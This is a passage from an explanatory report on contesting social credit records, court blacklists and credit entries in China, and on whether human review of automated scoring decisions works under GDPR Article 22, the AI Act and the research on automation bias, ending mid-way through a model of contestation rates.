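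According to CMS, a national social credit law has made no visible progress since the government published a draft in November 2022. Local governments are still making rules. Chaoyang, a city in Liaoning province, has adopted the *Chaoyang Social Credit Regulations* (2026), which cover individuals as well as organizations and include a chapter on the rights of the people recorded.

### Having an accurate record lifted

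The March 2025 opinions called for a single national procedure for credit restoration. The State Council's plan followed in June, and Gov.cn's *China rolls out plan to improve credit repair system* (2025) summarizes it in English. The plan made Credit China the common entry point for applications, although the market regulator still handles its own records through a separate company register. It also encouraged agencies to send an explanation of credit restoration with the penalty, according to the full text forwarded to local departments by the social credit office of Wugang (2025), a city in Henan province. The detailed rules are in the NDRC's *Measures for the Administration of Credit Restoration*, in force since April 1, 2026.

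Under the measures, agencies sort bad records by seriousness. The display period runs from the date of the official decision.

| Category | Typical records | Display period | Earliest application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Warnings, on-the-spot penalties, small fines | Normally none, at most 3 months | Once the obligations are met |
| General | Larger fines, confiscation of goods | 3 months to 1 year | After 3 months |
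| Serious | Very large fines, loss of a license, forced closure, blacklisting for serious offenses | 1 to 3 years | After 1 year |

Each ministry can define these categories for its own field, so what counts as a "small" fine varies. If one decision combines several penalties, the longest period applies.

An applicant goes through these steps:

1. She corrects the conduct and meets every obligation in the decision, such as paying the fine.
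2. She waits until the minimum display period ends.
3. She applies through Credit China, free of charge, with proof and a public written promise that her documents are genuine.
4. The authority that created the record has three working days to accept the application and seven more to decide. It can take another ten for a complicated case, and must give reasons for a refusal.
5. If the application succeeds, the authorities stop displaying, sharing and using the record, and lift the penalties attached to it. Private credit services that copy Credit China's data have to update theirs.

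A restaurant company that received a large fine on April 1, 2026, and paid it that week could apply on July 1 to have the record lifted, and should receive an answer by July 15. If it never applied, the record would normally stay on display until April 1, 2027. A company that submits false documents gets a new record, displayed for three years, and cannot have the old one lifted during that time.

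Restoration resembles algorithmic recourse in that people learn what to change to get a better result, but the conditions for restoration are public and the same for everyone with a similar record.

Much of this suits companies better than individuals. CMS's *Corporate Reputation in China* explains the measures to businesses as a way to manage their reputation, and the typical penalties, such as losing an operating license, mostly affect businesses. The general right to restoration covers individuals. The NDRC also says that Credit China will in principle not display individuals' records. This protects them, but the NDRC does not promise that agencies will stop sharing those records with one another, so officials may be able to see a record that the person cannot find on the public site.

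### Objecting to a record that is wrong

Someone with a false record can object through Credit China or directly to the authority that created the record. Credit China must forward objections to the authority within one working day. The authority has seven working days from accepting an objection to check it. It can take longer if it tells the person in advance, and the measures set no limit on the extension. People can also object to how long a record is displayed or to a refusal to restore their credit. The measures don't provide for hiding a record while the authority checks it.

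According to CMS, an objection through Credit China leads only to a review of whether the record has errors or omissions, has expired, or differs from the original decision. An objection made directly to the authority leads to a review of the substance. A company that the market regulator has blacklisted has 30 days to object directly.

An objection through either channel should correct the website if it lists the restaurant's ¥5,000 fine as ¥50,000. But if the inspector mistook the restaurant for the one next door, the website will match the decision, and a review limited to comparing the two will not reveal the mistake. An American consumer has the same problem when her lender confirms a false debt by checking its own faulty database.

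Some blacklists for individuals work better. Under rules from 2018, passengers who misbehave on planes can lose the right to fly for a year, but the ban starts only after the aviation authority has published their names and allowed seven working days for objections. Anyone who objects in that time gets an answer before the ban takes effect.

### The courts' list of judgment defaulters

The Supreme People's Court (2017) set the rules for the best-known blacklist. Courts must list debtors who can comply with a judgment but refuse, as well as those who obstruct enforcement, hide assets, violate the rules on reporting property, break a spending ban, or abandon a settlement without good reason. Minors are exempt, and so are debtors who have given sufficient security or whose seized property would cover the debt.

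Courts publish the defaulter's name, sex, age and details of the debt online. Cao (2026), in *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings*, says the site partly obscures identity card numbers. Listing also brings a spending ban that covers flights, high-speed trains, expensive hotels, home purchases and high-fee private schools for the debtor's children. Courts can also impose the ban on debtors who are not on the list, so a debtor removed from the list should check that the court has lifted the ban as well.

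The court warns the debtor in the notice that starts enforcement. If it then decides to list her, it must serve her with a written decision giving its reasons. Debtors do not always find out this way. Human Rights Watch reported in 2017 that the lawyer Li Xiaolin learned of his listing when he could not buy a plane ticket home from a work trip. He thought he had complied with a court order to apologize in a defamation case, but the court had later found his apology insincere.

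A debtor listed for refusing to pay should be removed from the list within three working days of paying in full. Debtors listed on other grounds stay on it for a fixed term of two years, which the court can extend by one to three years in the worst cases. Payment does not automatically end a fixed term, though the court may remove the entry early. Some local courts have gone further. *Implementing Rules on Credit Restoration for Judgment Defaulters* (2020), published on Suzhou's credit website, tells courts that they should generally hide all of a debtor's entries once she has paid.

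A debtor who thinks her listing is wrong can apply to the court that listed her for a correction. Suppose a woman is on the list for refusing to pay a supplier ¥50,000, although she has no money. The court has 15 days to examine her application and, if it agrees, must correct the record within three working days. If it refuses, she has ten days to ask the next higher court for a review, which can take another 15 days. The process can take about 40 days, plus the time needed to serve the decisions, and she stays on the list throughout. If she borrowed the ¥50,000 from a relative and paid the debt, the court would remove her within three working days.

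A court must also remove a person from the list if it closes the enforcement case for lack of assets and at least two searches of its online property system find none. The Suzhou rules space those searches six months apart, so someone who should never have been listed could spend half a year on the list before this rule helped them.

### Court decisions about who is unable to pay

The Supreme People's Court has tried to make courts separate debtors who won't pay from those who can't. In 2025 it published nine model cases, which the state television reporter Zhang Sai described in *Strictly Distinguishing Untrustworthy from Incapable Judgment Debtors* (2025). In one, a debtor owed compensation to three relatives over a traffic accident. The court found that the debtor had been trying to pay but had fallen into hardship, and so was unable to pay. It arranged a settlement and used judicial assistance,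 a form of public aid, to close the case. Other courts gave struggling companies a grace period of one to three months before listing them, and some then settled or paid.

A debtor identified as Di asked a court to lift the listing and the spending ban, citing cancer treatment in Beijing and elsewhere. The court temporarily lifted both. Di then travelled repeatedly to Hong Kong and Macau to spend money and gamble, and now faces criminal liability for refusing to obey the judgment. The case helps explain why judges hesitate to lift restrictions based on a debtor's own account.

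The court picked these cases to instruct other judges, so they show what good practice should look like rather than how often it happens. According to the summaries, no debtor in the nine cases proved that an existing listing was wrong.

### Reconsideration and lawsuits

When an agency rather than a court made the record, the affected person can challenge the underlying decision through administrative reconsideration or administrative litigation. Reconsideration is a review, usually by the local government that the agency answers to. The person normally has 60 days to apply, and the reviewer has 60 days to decide. Litigation is a lawsuit against the agency, which has to prove that it acted lawfully. The person has six months from learning of the decision to sue, or up to a year if the agency never told them that they could. The Supreme People's Court clarified how these periods run in an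 interpretation in force since May 2026, which LexisNexis summarized in *SPC Issues Interpretation* (2026).

If a business wins its review or lawsuit, the agency must report the new outcome and Credit China must delete or amend the entry. Until then the record stays online, unless the reviewer or the court orders a halt. The restaurant could easily spend more than six months in court with its fine still on display, whereas paying the fine and applying for restoration would take three and a half months. The measures don't bar it from doing both at once, but once the record is gone, it has little reason to keep paying a lawyer to prove that the inspector was wrong.

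People can also challenge automated decisions in court. Xixin Wang, who wrote the Chinese part of Zußner and Wang's *Case 1* (2026), considers an imaginary case in which an online platform blocks a restaurant owner's application for a public bonus. Wang concludes that a Chinese court could examine how the algorithm worked, whether it used fixed rules or machine learning. The owner could request the eligibility criteria under open government rules and ask for an explanation under the Personal Information Protection Law, which also lets people refuse decisions made entirely by machine. But that law protects individuals, while the social credit ratings calculated by software mostly cover companies, so a firm with a poor tax grade would have to rely on the ordinary procedures.

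Courts also have limited power over the conditions for blacklisting. Someone suing an agency can ask the judge to review a low-level policy document behind the decision, but not a ministry's formal rules. The March 2025 opinions tell ministries to set their blacklist conditions in formal rules. This makes the conditions clearer and more stable, but it also means that a person can't argue in an ordinary lawsuit that a condition should not exist, although she can still argue that she did not meet it.

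Nobody can sue an agency over the judgment defaulter list, because a court lists people as part of enforcing its judgment. The higher court's review is the last regular step in challenging a listing.

### What the figures count

Courts added 2.34 million entries to the defaulter list in 2025 and reported 2.67 million credit restorations, according to Huanqiu's *Supreme People's Court Keeps Up the Pressure on Defaulters* (2026). In 2024 they added 2.46 million entries and reported 2.82 million restorations, according to Zhang, and the number of people on the list fell for the first time in ten years. These are counts of entries and exits, so the same person can appear more than once.

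The published restoration figure doesn't separate people who paid from those who settled, whose listing term ended or who turned out to have nothing to pay with. It also doesn't show how many listings the courts withdrew as mistakes, so it can't be used to estimate how often objections succeed. The court has admitted that irregular enforcement happens and is fairly prominent in some regions, which suggests that some listings are wrong.

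People's Daily (2026) reported that the tax authority graded 54.7 million businesses in 2026, and that 18.2 million of them had corrected a fault and restored their credit. Only 3.9 million of those, about one in five, moved up a grade as a result. The rest had corrected a fault without changing the grade that banks and officials see.

There are no published national totals for objections to Credit China or their outcomes. Courts accepted more than 330,000 first-instance administrative cases in 2025, as GMT8 Press reported in *Supreme Court* (2026), but this covers all disputes with the government, and no breakdown shows how many were about credit records. We can't calculate from these figures how often social credit records are contested or reversed.

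### Small debts that the central bank stopped showing

The largest recent act of relief for individuals needed no application. On December 22, 2025, the central bank announced that its credit register would stop showing small overdue debts that people had since repaid. The notice from the People's Bank of China (2025) set these conditions:

- The overdue entry arose between January 1, 2020 and December 31, 2025.
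- It was for no more than ¥10,000, or about $1,400.
- The borrower repaid it in full by March 31, 2026.

Under the central bank's one-off credit restoration policy, overdue entries disappeared on January 1, 2026, for people who had repaid by the end of November 2025. For those who repaid later, they disappeared by the end of the month after repayment. The policy applied regardless of lender or loan type. The software changed the repayment status to normal and the overdue amount to zero, according to *Central Bank Announces One-off Credit Restoration Policy* by *Securities Times* reporter He Jueyuan (2025). Without the policy, the entries would have stayed visible for five years.

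A Beijing shop owner told reporters that he had fallen behind on his credit card in 2021, when his shop was temporarily closed. He had paid off the debt, but the record was still keeping him from getting a mortgage, according to Zhejiang Law Daily (2025). The central bank's one-off credit restoration policy did not cover arrears from 2026, so people with outstanding debts had to settle them by their next due date. The president of the Bank of Beijing gave the example of a borrower who owed ¥1,000 on the tenth of each month and was ¥2,000 behind at the end of December. That borrower had to settle by January 10, according to Huanqiu's *The Central Bank's One-off Credit Restoration Policy Takes Effect* (2026).

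The policy had cleared the bad records of more than one million people in the Beijing area alone by late April 2026, GMT8 Press reported in *In the Beijing area* (2026). None of them had to write a letter or prove hardship. If a qualifying entry was still showing, the borrower could call the register's hotline or visit a counter, and the register had 30 days to deal with it.

The central bank's deputy governor, Zou Lan, said the policy would reflect people's real creditworthiness more accurately. Deleting true information usually makes a record less accurate, but he could be right if a payment missed during a pandemic closure is a poor guide to whether someone will repay now. However, the central bank did not ask why people had fallen behind, and the period ran to the end of 2025, long after the closures. The ¥10,000 limit is equally crude, since a debt of ¥10,001 did not qualify.

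The policy also did little for people whose records were false. A woman with a stranger's ¥3,000 debt in her file could have had the entry hidden by paying the debt. Otherwise she had to object in the ordinary way, to the lender or the register, which must mark the entry as disputed and answer within 20 days.

### A way back, or a reward for obedience

The official case for the system starts with the people who are owed money. Someone who wins a judgment for unpaid wages or child support gets nothing until the debtor pays, and debtors can easily hide assets. The courts say that 18.9 million debtors had complied by the end of 2025 because of the system's pressure. Some would presumably have paid anyway, but the threat of losing air travel probably had some effect.

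On this view, the penalties are proportionate and temporary. The NDRC said in 2023 that it would not punish anyone permanently and wanted people to correct their conduct and rebuild their credit, according to China Justice Observer's *Rebuild Credit after Discipline* (2023). The NDRC also said that restoration changes the information and does not whitewash the conduct. The newer rules fit that account. Minor faults mostly stay off the website, every display period has a ceiling, and agencies cannot invent penalties. In a 2018 notice, the NDRC and the central bank endorsed the slogan that whoever breaks trust in one place should face restrictions everywhere, so that they could hardly take a step. In 2026, a professor quoted in People's Daily praised the new tax rules for breaking that pattern.

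Critics see the same procedure as a way to secure obedience. In *"Rule of Trust"* (2018), Yu-Jie Chen, Ching-Fu Lin and Han-Wei Liu argued that the system makes basic rights depend on past trustworthiness, which officials can define loosely. Chinese administrative lawyers, including Shen Kui of Peking University, have objected to penalties that have no real connection to the offense. For example, the spending ban on debtors affects where their children go to school, even though the children did not default on anything.

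Restoration doesn't answer these objections, because it is open only to people who have already done what the authority demanded. The authority that made the record also decides on restoration and is the first to review any objection. Central policy has been adding lists while shortening display periods. The March 2025 opinions called for new blacklists in real estate, the internet, the labor market and long-term energy contracts. They required each list to have a basis in law or central policy. But a local regulation is enough to support a penalty that reduces people's rights, so a city whose legislature can pass such a regulation can supply its own legal basis, subject to the province's approval.

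Backer's commentary falls between these views. He thinks rivalry among officials and the influence of older ways of governing have curbed the early ambition to score everyone and everything, but that the new legal framework still leaves large areas to administrative discretion.

The official account is convincing about penalties, which have become shorter and more predictable, but the critics are right about remedies. The rules make paying faster than objecting at almost every point, even for people who owe nothing. The published figures cover restorations, which officials present as successes, but not mistakes. The Supreme People's Court could settle part of the argument by publishing how many listings its courts have withdrawn because the debtor should never have been listed. The 2017 rules separate these withdrawals from removals after payment, so the courts should be able to count them.

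## What the human reviewer can and does change

When a Chinese court lists a debtor as a defaulter, the court's president signs the decision and a higher court can later review it. Most scoring systems also allow human involvement at two points. A caseworker or loan officer may see the score before the decision, and a reviewer may hear a challenge afterward. Institutions often answer criticism of their software by saying that a human is involved, without saying at which point or what that person is allowed to change.

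### A person before the decision and a person after it

Suppose a welfare agency's software recommends cutting the benefits of 10,000 people and is wrong about 500 of them. A caseworker checks each recommendation before it takes effect, but she hasn't heard from the claimants, and the files usually don't show which recommendations are wrong. Suppose she approves them all. Afterward 300 people appeal, and 150 of them are right.

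The appeal reviewer therefore finds an error in half the files, and each file includes the claimant's account of what went wrong. If she overturns 140 decisions, she will look far more independent than the caseworker, although she may be no more careful. She also never sees the cases of the 350 people who were wrongly cut off and did not appeal.

A high success rate on appeal is therefore not evidence that caseworkers check the software. It may even mean that they don't, since careful caseworkers would have caught many of the errors earlier. Evidence about caseworkers is equally weak evidence about appeals. Most experiments on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, put people in the caseworker's position, but a reviewer faces the different pressure of having to tell her own employer that it was wrong. In Australia, tribunal members from outside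 the department rejected Robodebt's averaging hundreds of times while the department went on using it.

### When European law counts a decision as automated

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. An organization may make such a decision only if a contract with the person requires it, a law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented. Even then, the person can generally give their point of view, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

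If a person really makes the decision, Article 22 does not apply, and the organization does not owe the applicant a human review afterward under that article. This gives companies a reason to add an employee who clicks "approve". Much of the case law is about how much that employee has to do.

In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (case C-634/21), the CJEU held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A German bank had refused someone a loan after receiving an unfavorable score from SCHUFA, the country's best-known credit bureau. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection, because the bank could not explain a score it hadn't calculated, and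 SCHUFA would have owed no explanation if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision.

The ruling also settled that people don't have to invoke Article 22 for it to apply, because it is a prohibition in principle, as Mike (2026) explains in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*. If people first had to learn of an automated decision and then object to it, the burden would fall on those least able to carry it.

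The CJEU set no percentage for "draws strongly", but an examiner can start by counting how many applicants below the pass mark got a loan anyway. The ruling also leaves open who should carry out the review. The bank's staff can grant a loan but can't recalculate the score. SCHUFA's staff would have to recheck it, so an applicant may have to ask both.

When the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on complaints by drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola on April 4, 2023, it looked at what human reviewers actually did. According to Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, the court treated several processes as automated decisions, including assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, calculating fraud probability scores and deactivating accounts on suspicion of fraud. Uber said that its staff checked the fraud signals before closing an account. The court was not convinced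 that this was much more than a symbolic act, partly because Uber had not explained the staff's qualifications. In practice, a company that relies on a human check has to be able to prove what the check consisted of.

From this and other European decisions, Mike concludes that human review doesn't satisfy Article 22 if the reviewers lack either criteria for interpreting the output or the authority to depart from it. Mike also argues that several automated steps can count together, and that a flag can fall under Article 22 if it changes someone's standing in a system and so affects what she can get later. On that reading, a welfare claimant who was repeatedly investigated because of her risk score might have a claim even if no single check cost her money. This is a scholar's argument, and claimants can't yet count on courts accepting it.

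For *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), researchers at HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, interviewed people involved in German bank lending. Banks commonly feed the credit score into a traffic light system. Green leads to approval and red to refusal, while a yellow case goes to a risk analyst who reviews the finances and decides. Front-desk staff can see the scores but cannot decide green or red cases, apart from occasional special solutions.

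Suppose 1,000 people apply and the system marks 600 green, 250 red and 150 yellow. The bank can truthfully say that its analysts decide 150 cases, but no analyst looks at the 250 red applications, whose applicants are the most likely to want a review. The SCHUFA ruling mainly concerns those 250 people.

### The rules in force in December 2026

Lawmakers have been changing these rules, so it is easy to cite one that no longer applies or does not apply yet.

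| Rule | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | In force and unchanged |
| European Commission's proposed rewrite of Article 22 | Not law; the EU institutions are still negotiating |
| AI Act duties on human oversight, for credit and public benefits | Apply from December 2, 2027 |
| United Kingdom's replacement for Article 22 | In force since February 2026 |

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened the rules on automated decisions. A British lender can now make a fully automated decision on most of the ordinary legal grounds for using data, including its own legitimate interests, unless the decision relies on sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. It must still tell the applicant about the decision, let her respond, and let her get human intervention and contest the result. The act treats a decision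 as solely automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", so British courts may have to answer the same question as the judges in Amsterdam.

The European Commission proposed its own changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if an employee could have made the decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The EU's data protection authorities also wanted to keep the prohibition in principle, according to Cuatrecasas' *EDPB and EDPS publish Joint Opinion on the Digital Omnibus Proposal*.

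Lawmakers have resisted the proposal too. An early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). In June, a draft report by two European Parliament committees largely preserved the existing safeguards on automated decisions, MLex reported in *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The proposal cannot take effect until the Council and Parliament agree. The Council settled its negotiating position on October 21, and Parliament should settle its own in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

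The British act and the Commission's proposal give organizations more freedom to make decisions without human involvement, while the people affected keep the right to human review afterward. That review therefore matters more, but it helps only those who ask for it.

DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) summarizes what the AI Act requires for the people who oversee high-risk systems. Article 14 requires developers to build these systems so that overseers can understand the systems' limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard the output or stop the system. Article 26 requires the organization using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 27 requires some organizations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using the system, and to describe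 their oversight and complaint arrangements. None of these articles sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026, but days earlier an EU amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), took effect and postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. The National Law Review reports that they now start on December 2, 2027 for credit assessment and other stand-alone high-risk uses. The act also generally exempts systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly, though public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. For now, a European claimant who wants to argue that a human check was a sham has to rely mainly on the GDPR and national law.

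### Polish advisers who almost never changed a profile

From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined how much support they could get. An adviser interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software added up points for factors such as age, education and work history. The adviser could override the resulting profile. Advisers did so in 0.58% of cases, according to figures published by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group.

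*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data, describes what made it hard for advisers to override the software. They had too much work, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override. The way the software presented its results made it hard to judge whether they fitted the person. Some local managers discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

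A low override rate can also mean that the software is accurate. Nobody published an error rate for the Polish profiles, so the 0.58% override rate alone doesn't prove that advisers missed mistakes. But if 5% of the profiles were wrong, advisers corrected at most about 12% of the errors (0.58 ÷ 5). An adviser whose manager had banned overrides would have left a profile unchanged whether it was right or wrong.

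The figure may understate the advisers' influence, because they recorded the answers that produced the profile. An adviser who wanted a different result could have interpreted an answer generously, and nobody would have counted that as an override.

### When people notice the machine's mistakes

The best-known evidence that staff can catch errors comes from a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. A statistical model gives each report a risk score from 1 to 20. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to do otherwise.

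For a time, a technical fault made the software miscalculate some inputs, so workers saw scores that were too high or too low. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the displayed scores with the ones the model should have produced. Their 2020 study found that call workers, who had not been told which scores were faulty, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even where overriding it required approval.

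The fault and the cases were real, which makes this stronger evidence than a laboratory test, although nobody assigned the errors at random. The workers probably did well because they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves, so a score that clashed with both would have stood out. The Polish adviser had only the interview that had produced the profile.

Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues found in 2022 that call workers in Allegheny also reduced a racial gap. The difference between the shares of Black and white children the county investigated was 9 percentage points with the workers deciding, and would have been 20 if the county had followed the model alone. This does not show that each of the workers' changes was correct.

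In a 2023 experiment that the EDPS describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The very experienced radiologists classified about 82% correctly when the suggestion was right and about 46% when it was wrong. The least experienced classified about 80% and 20% correctly. Years of training and access to the images were not enough to protect them from wrong suggestions.

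Explanations don't reliably help either. In a 2021 experiment, also in the EDPS paper, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for imaginary patients, some with a recommendation from a machine-learning system. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. A simple list of reasons for a credit refusal could have the same effect on a reviewer, but a test on drug choices can't establish that.

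Three Dutch experiments came closer to the work of officials. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc asked participants to make decisions in an imaginary case about teachers' contracts, with advice from either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no automation bias in any of the experiments, meaning that participants did not follow the algorithm more than they followed the expert. In the second, with 904 participants, people were more inclined to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from the algorithm or the expert. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, did not find this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the childcare benefits scandal, then in the news, had made officials more alert to discrimination. If so, this alertness might fade.

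In the largest recent study, published in 2025, researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran experiments with 1,400 professionals in human resources and credit, alongside interviews and workshops. Some participants decided without advice, while others got recommendations from one of two AI systems, only one of which the researchers had designed to reduce bias. According to the EDPS's summary, participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They also tended to put the company's interests ahead of fairness, whether the company had stated those interests or only implied them.

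A bank that relies on its loan officers to remove discrimination from a model would need evidence that its own staff behave differently. The HIIG interviews give some reason for doubt, since some employees didn't know whether their bank used fixed rules or AI. The banks mostly used fixed if-then rules. The interviews also include a good example of what people can add. A business customer adviser said he would never have expected the bank to offer a mortgage to parents on parental leave, whose income had temporarily dropped, but a caseworker told him the situation was understandable and to process the application by hand.

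These results are more consistent than they look. Staff corrected the machine's output when they had information of their own and were used to making the judgment themselves. They corrected it less when it was the most authoritative information they had, or when their employer preferred the machine's answer. None of the studies tested how people decide appeals.

### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

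In 2022 Ben Green reviewed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argued that they share two flaws. One is that the evidence suggests people can't do what the policies expect of them. In his 2019 experiments with Yiling Chen, online participants predicted whether defendants would reoffend or fail to appear in court, and whether borrowers would repay. The algorithm's advice made their predictions more accurate, but participants could not tell how accurate the advice was and did not rely on it more when it was better.

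Green also argues that a promise of human oversight makes it easier for a government to adopt a flawed or controversial system, because the oversight seems to answer any objection. If the system then harms people, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the output rather than on the officials who bought the software or the company that sold it. Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan before the agency could go ahead.

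In its paper, the EDPS accepts much of the diagnosis. It warns against treating human oversight as a safety net that excuses defective software, and says the operator should not become a scapegoat. It cites Robodebt as an example of managers rewarding staff for volume over accuracy. But it holds that oversight can work if the operator has the means to intervene, the information to judge the output, the freedom to override it, and intentions that fit the job. These four conditions come from earlier research.

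Several practical replies to Green follow from these conditions. Agencies can include examples of the system's failures in training, since research suggests that people rely on a machine less blindly after seeing it fail. Managers can give reviewers enough time to read the file and make clear that they may overrule the output without having to defend themselves. Reviewers can record their own judgment before seeing the score, as some radiology departments do, so that they can compare the two. The agency can also log each override with the reason, so that repeated corrections lead to a change in the software.

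Green could reply that all of this is plausible but mostly untested in the agencies that promise it. The Polish rules gave advisers authority on paper. Working conditions also tend to get worse after agencies introduce a system, because they usually buy software to handle more cases with fewer staff. Giving each reviewer enough time to redo the work would eliminate much of the saving.

Much of the disagreement about human review depends on what would happen without it. If software would otherwise decide alone, a reviewer who catches a third of the errors is worth having. Michigan's fraud findings, for example, were wrong far less often when staff had played some part, although the cases may have differed in other ways. If the agency would otherwise not have used the software, the presence of that reviewer may have persuaded lawmakers to allow a system that still harms people through the two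 thirds of errors left uncorrected.

Green's demand for evidence in advance seems right for systems that impose debts or refusals, because a trial that tests staff on known errors costs little compared with repaying thousands of people. The EDPS puts more emphasis on checking systems while they are in use. Its paper calls for regular external audits and describes the legal scholar Johann Laux's proposal to require organizations to justify a system in writing, rotate its supervisors and publish tests of how well the oversight works. An agency could use largely the same tests before and after it introduces a system.

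The EDPS has since turned its advice into a checklist for EU institutions, which DLA Piper also recommends to companies. The checklist covers roles, training, escalation procedures, decision logs, appeals, and the authority to override or suspend a system. It also includes measures such as how often staff override outputs, how many errors they detect and how quickly they react. DLA Piper warns that if a system needs frequent manual correction to avoid harm, the organization should reconsider the system rather than treat the reviewers as a permanent workaround.

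### How to tell whether a review is real

The EDPS points out that the time a reviewer needs depends on the question. Confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes a moment, but judging whether the driver broke the law takes longer. An auditor can time a few experienced staff as they properly review some complete files. If a proper review takes 20 minutes and the agency expects each reviewer to complete 50 a day, a reviewer would need almost 17 hours a day. The logs may also show how long each file was open, although a file can be open when no one is reviewing it.

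The reviewer should be able to get evidence the software lacked by reading the person's documents, calling her, and asking third parties for records. A reviewer who can open only the database that the software used will confirm its errors, much as Equifax did when it accepted lenders' replies without reviewing them. An auditor can usefully count the files in which someone added new information before deciding and, for appeals, check whether the reviewer's reasons respond to what the claimant wrote.

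The written rules should say who can change the automated output and on what grounds, and the auditor should ask for recent examples of someone doing so. A reviewer may be able to change the data but not the rule. For example, a Centrelink officer removed a fortnight from Deanna Amato's debt but left the averaging in place. A front-desk employee who can only forward an application is not a reviewer, even if the bank describes her as one in its policy.

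Reviewers should not be penalized for disagreeing with the system. In many systems, a reviewer can accept the output with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it. DLA Piper notes that this imbalance can turn a recommendation into the real decision. Requiring reasons is sensible, so it is better to ask for a short reason either way. The auditor should also look at productivity targets and at what happened to staff whose overrides turned out to be mistaken. Staff will notice if those colleagues were warned and colleagues who accepted a wrong output were not.

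An override rate is hard to interpret without an estimate of how often the software is wrong. An external audit cited by the EDPS found that Spanish police followed the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. That could mean that the recommendations were good or that officers followed them without thinking them through.

An auditor can estimate what share of the software's errors staff catch by drawing a random sample of outputs that staff accepted and having a fresh team decide those cases with full evidence, without seeing the software's answer. Suppose an agency processed 10,000 outputs last year and staff overrode 300. The team examines 400 of the 9,700 accepted outputs and finds 24 wrong, or 6%, which implies about 580 errors among all the accepted outputs. Even if all 300 overrides were right, staff caught about 300 of 880 errors,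 or 34%. With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly lie between 27% and 45%.

The auditor also has to sample the overrides, because some will have replaced a correct output with a wrong one. The two agencies in this table use the same software and have the same override rate of 5%.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong outputs | 800 | 800 |
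| Overrides | 500 | 500 |
| Overrides that fixed an error | 450 | 100 |
| Overrides that spoiled a correct output | 50 | 400 |
| Wrong decisions after review | 400 | 1,100 |

Two agencies can have the same override rate even if staff at one halve the number of errors and staff at the other leave more errors than there would be without review. A regulator who looked only at override rates would rate the agencies equally.

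Sampling finds mistakes after they have affected people, and it does nothing for those outside the sample, as the EDPS notes. An agency can test its reviewers before any harm occurs by adding made-up files with known errors to their normal work. Airport security tests X-ray screeners this way, projecting images of weapons onto real bags and telling the screeners at once whether they missed one. A welfare agency could add a few invented claimants each week, some with income in the wrong month or a stranger's debt, and remove the files before anyone sends a letter. It would then know what share of such errors its staff catch, and could run the same test on the people who hear appeals.

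## What contestation rates show and what they hide

An agency that plants false files to test its reviewers knows how many errors it planted, but it rarely knows how many of its real decisions were wrong. Instead, it publishes how many people challenged a decision and how many of them won. These two counts can't show whether the decisions were right, though officials tend to treat few challenges as a sign that they were, and critics tend to treat many successful challenges as a sign that they weren't.

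### Two systems with the same figures

For a set of adverse decisions, let

- *e* be the share that are wrong
- *c₁* be the chance that a wronged person contests, and *c₀* the chance that a rightly treated person does
- *s₁* be the chance that a wronged person who contests wins, and *s₀* the chance that a rightly treated person who contests wins

If the institution decides every challenge, the rates are

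contestation rate = *e*·*c₁* + (1 − *e*)·*c₀*

reversal rate = [*e*·*c₁*·*s₁* + (1 − *e*)·*c₀*·*s₀*] ÷ contestation rate

correction rate = *c₁*·*s₁*

The share of errors corrected through challenges is the chance that a wronged person contests multiplied by the chance that they then win. Any errors the institution fixes without a challenge are additional. An institution can calculate its contestation and reversal rates from its own records, but these give it only two equations with five unknowns, so very different systems can produce the same two rates.

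Suppose two agencies each make 100,000 adverse decisions. At both, people who contest a decision win 80% of the time if they were wronged and 10% of the time if they were not.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Wronged people who contest | 500 | 500 |
| Rightly treated people who contest | 900 | 900 |
| Challenges in total | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| Wronged people who win | 400 | 400 |
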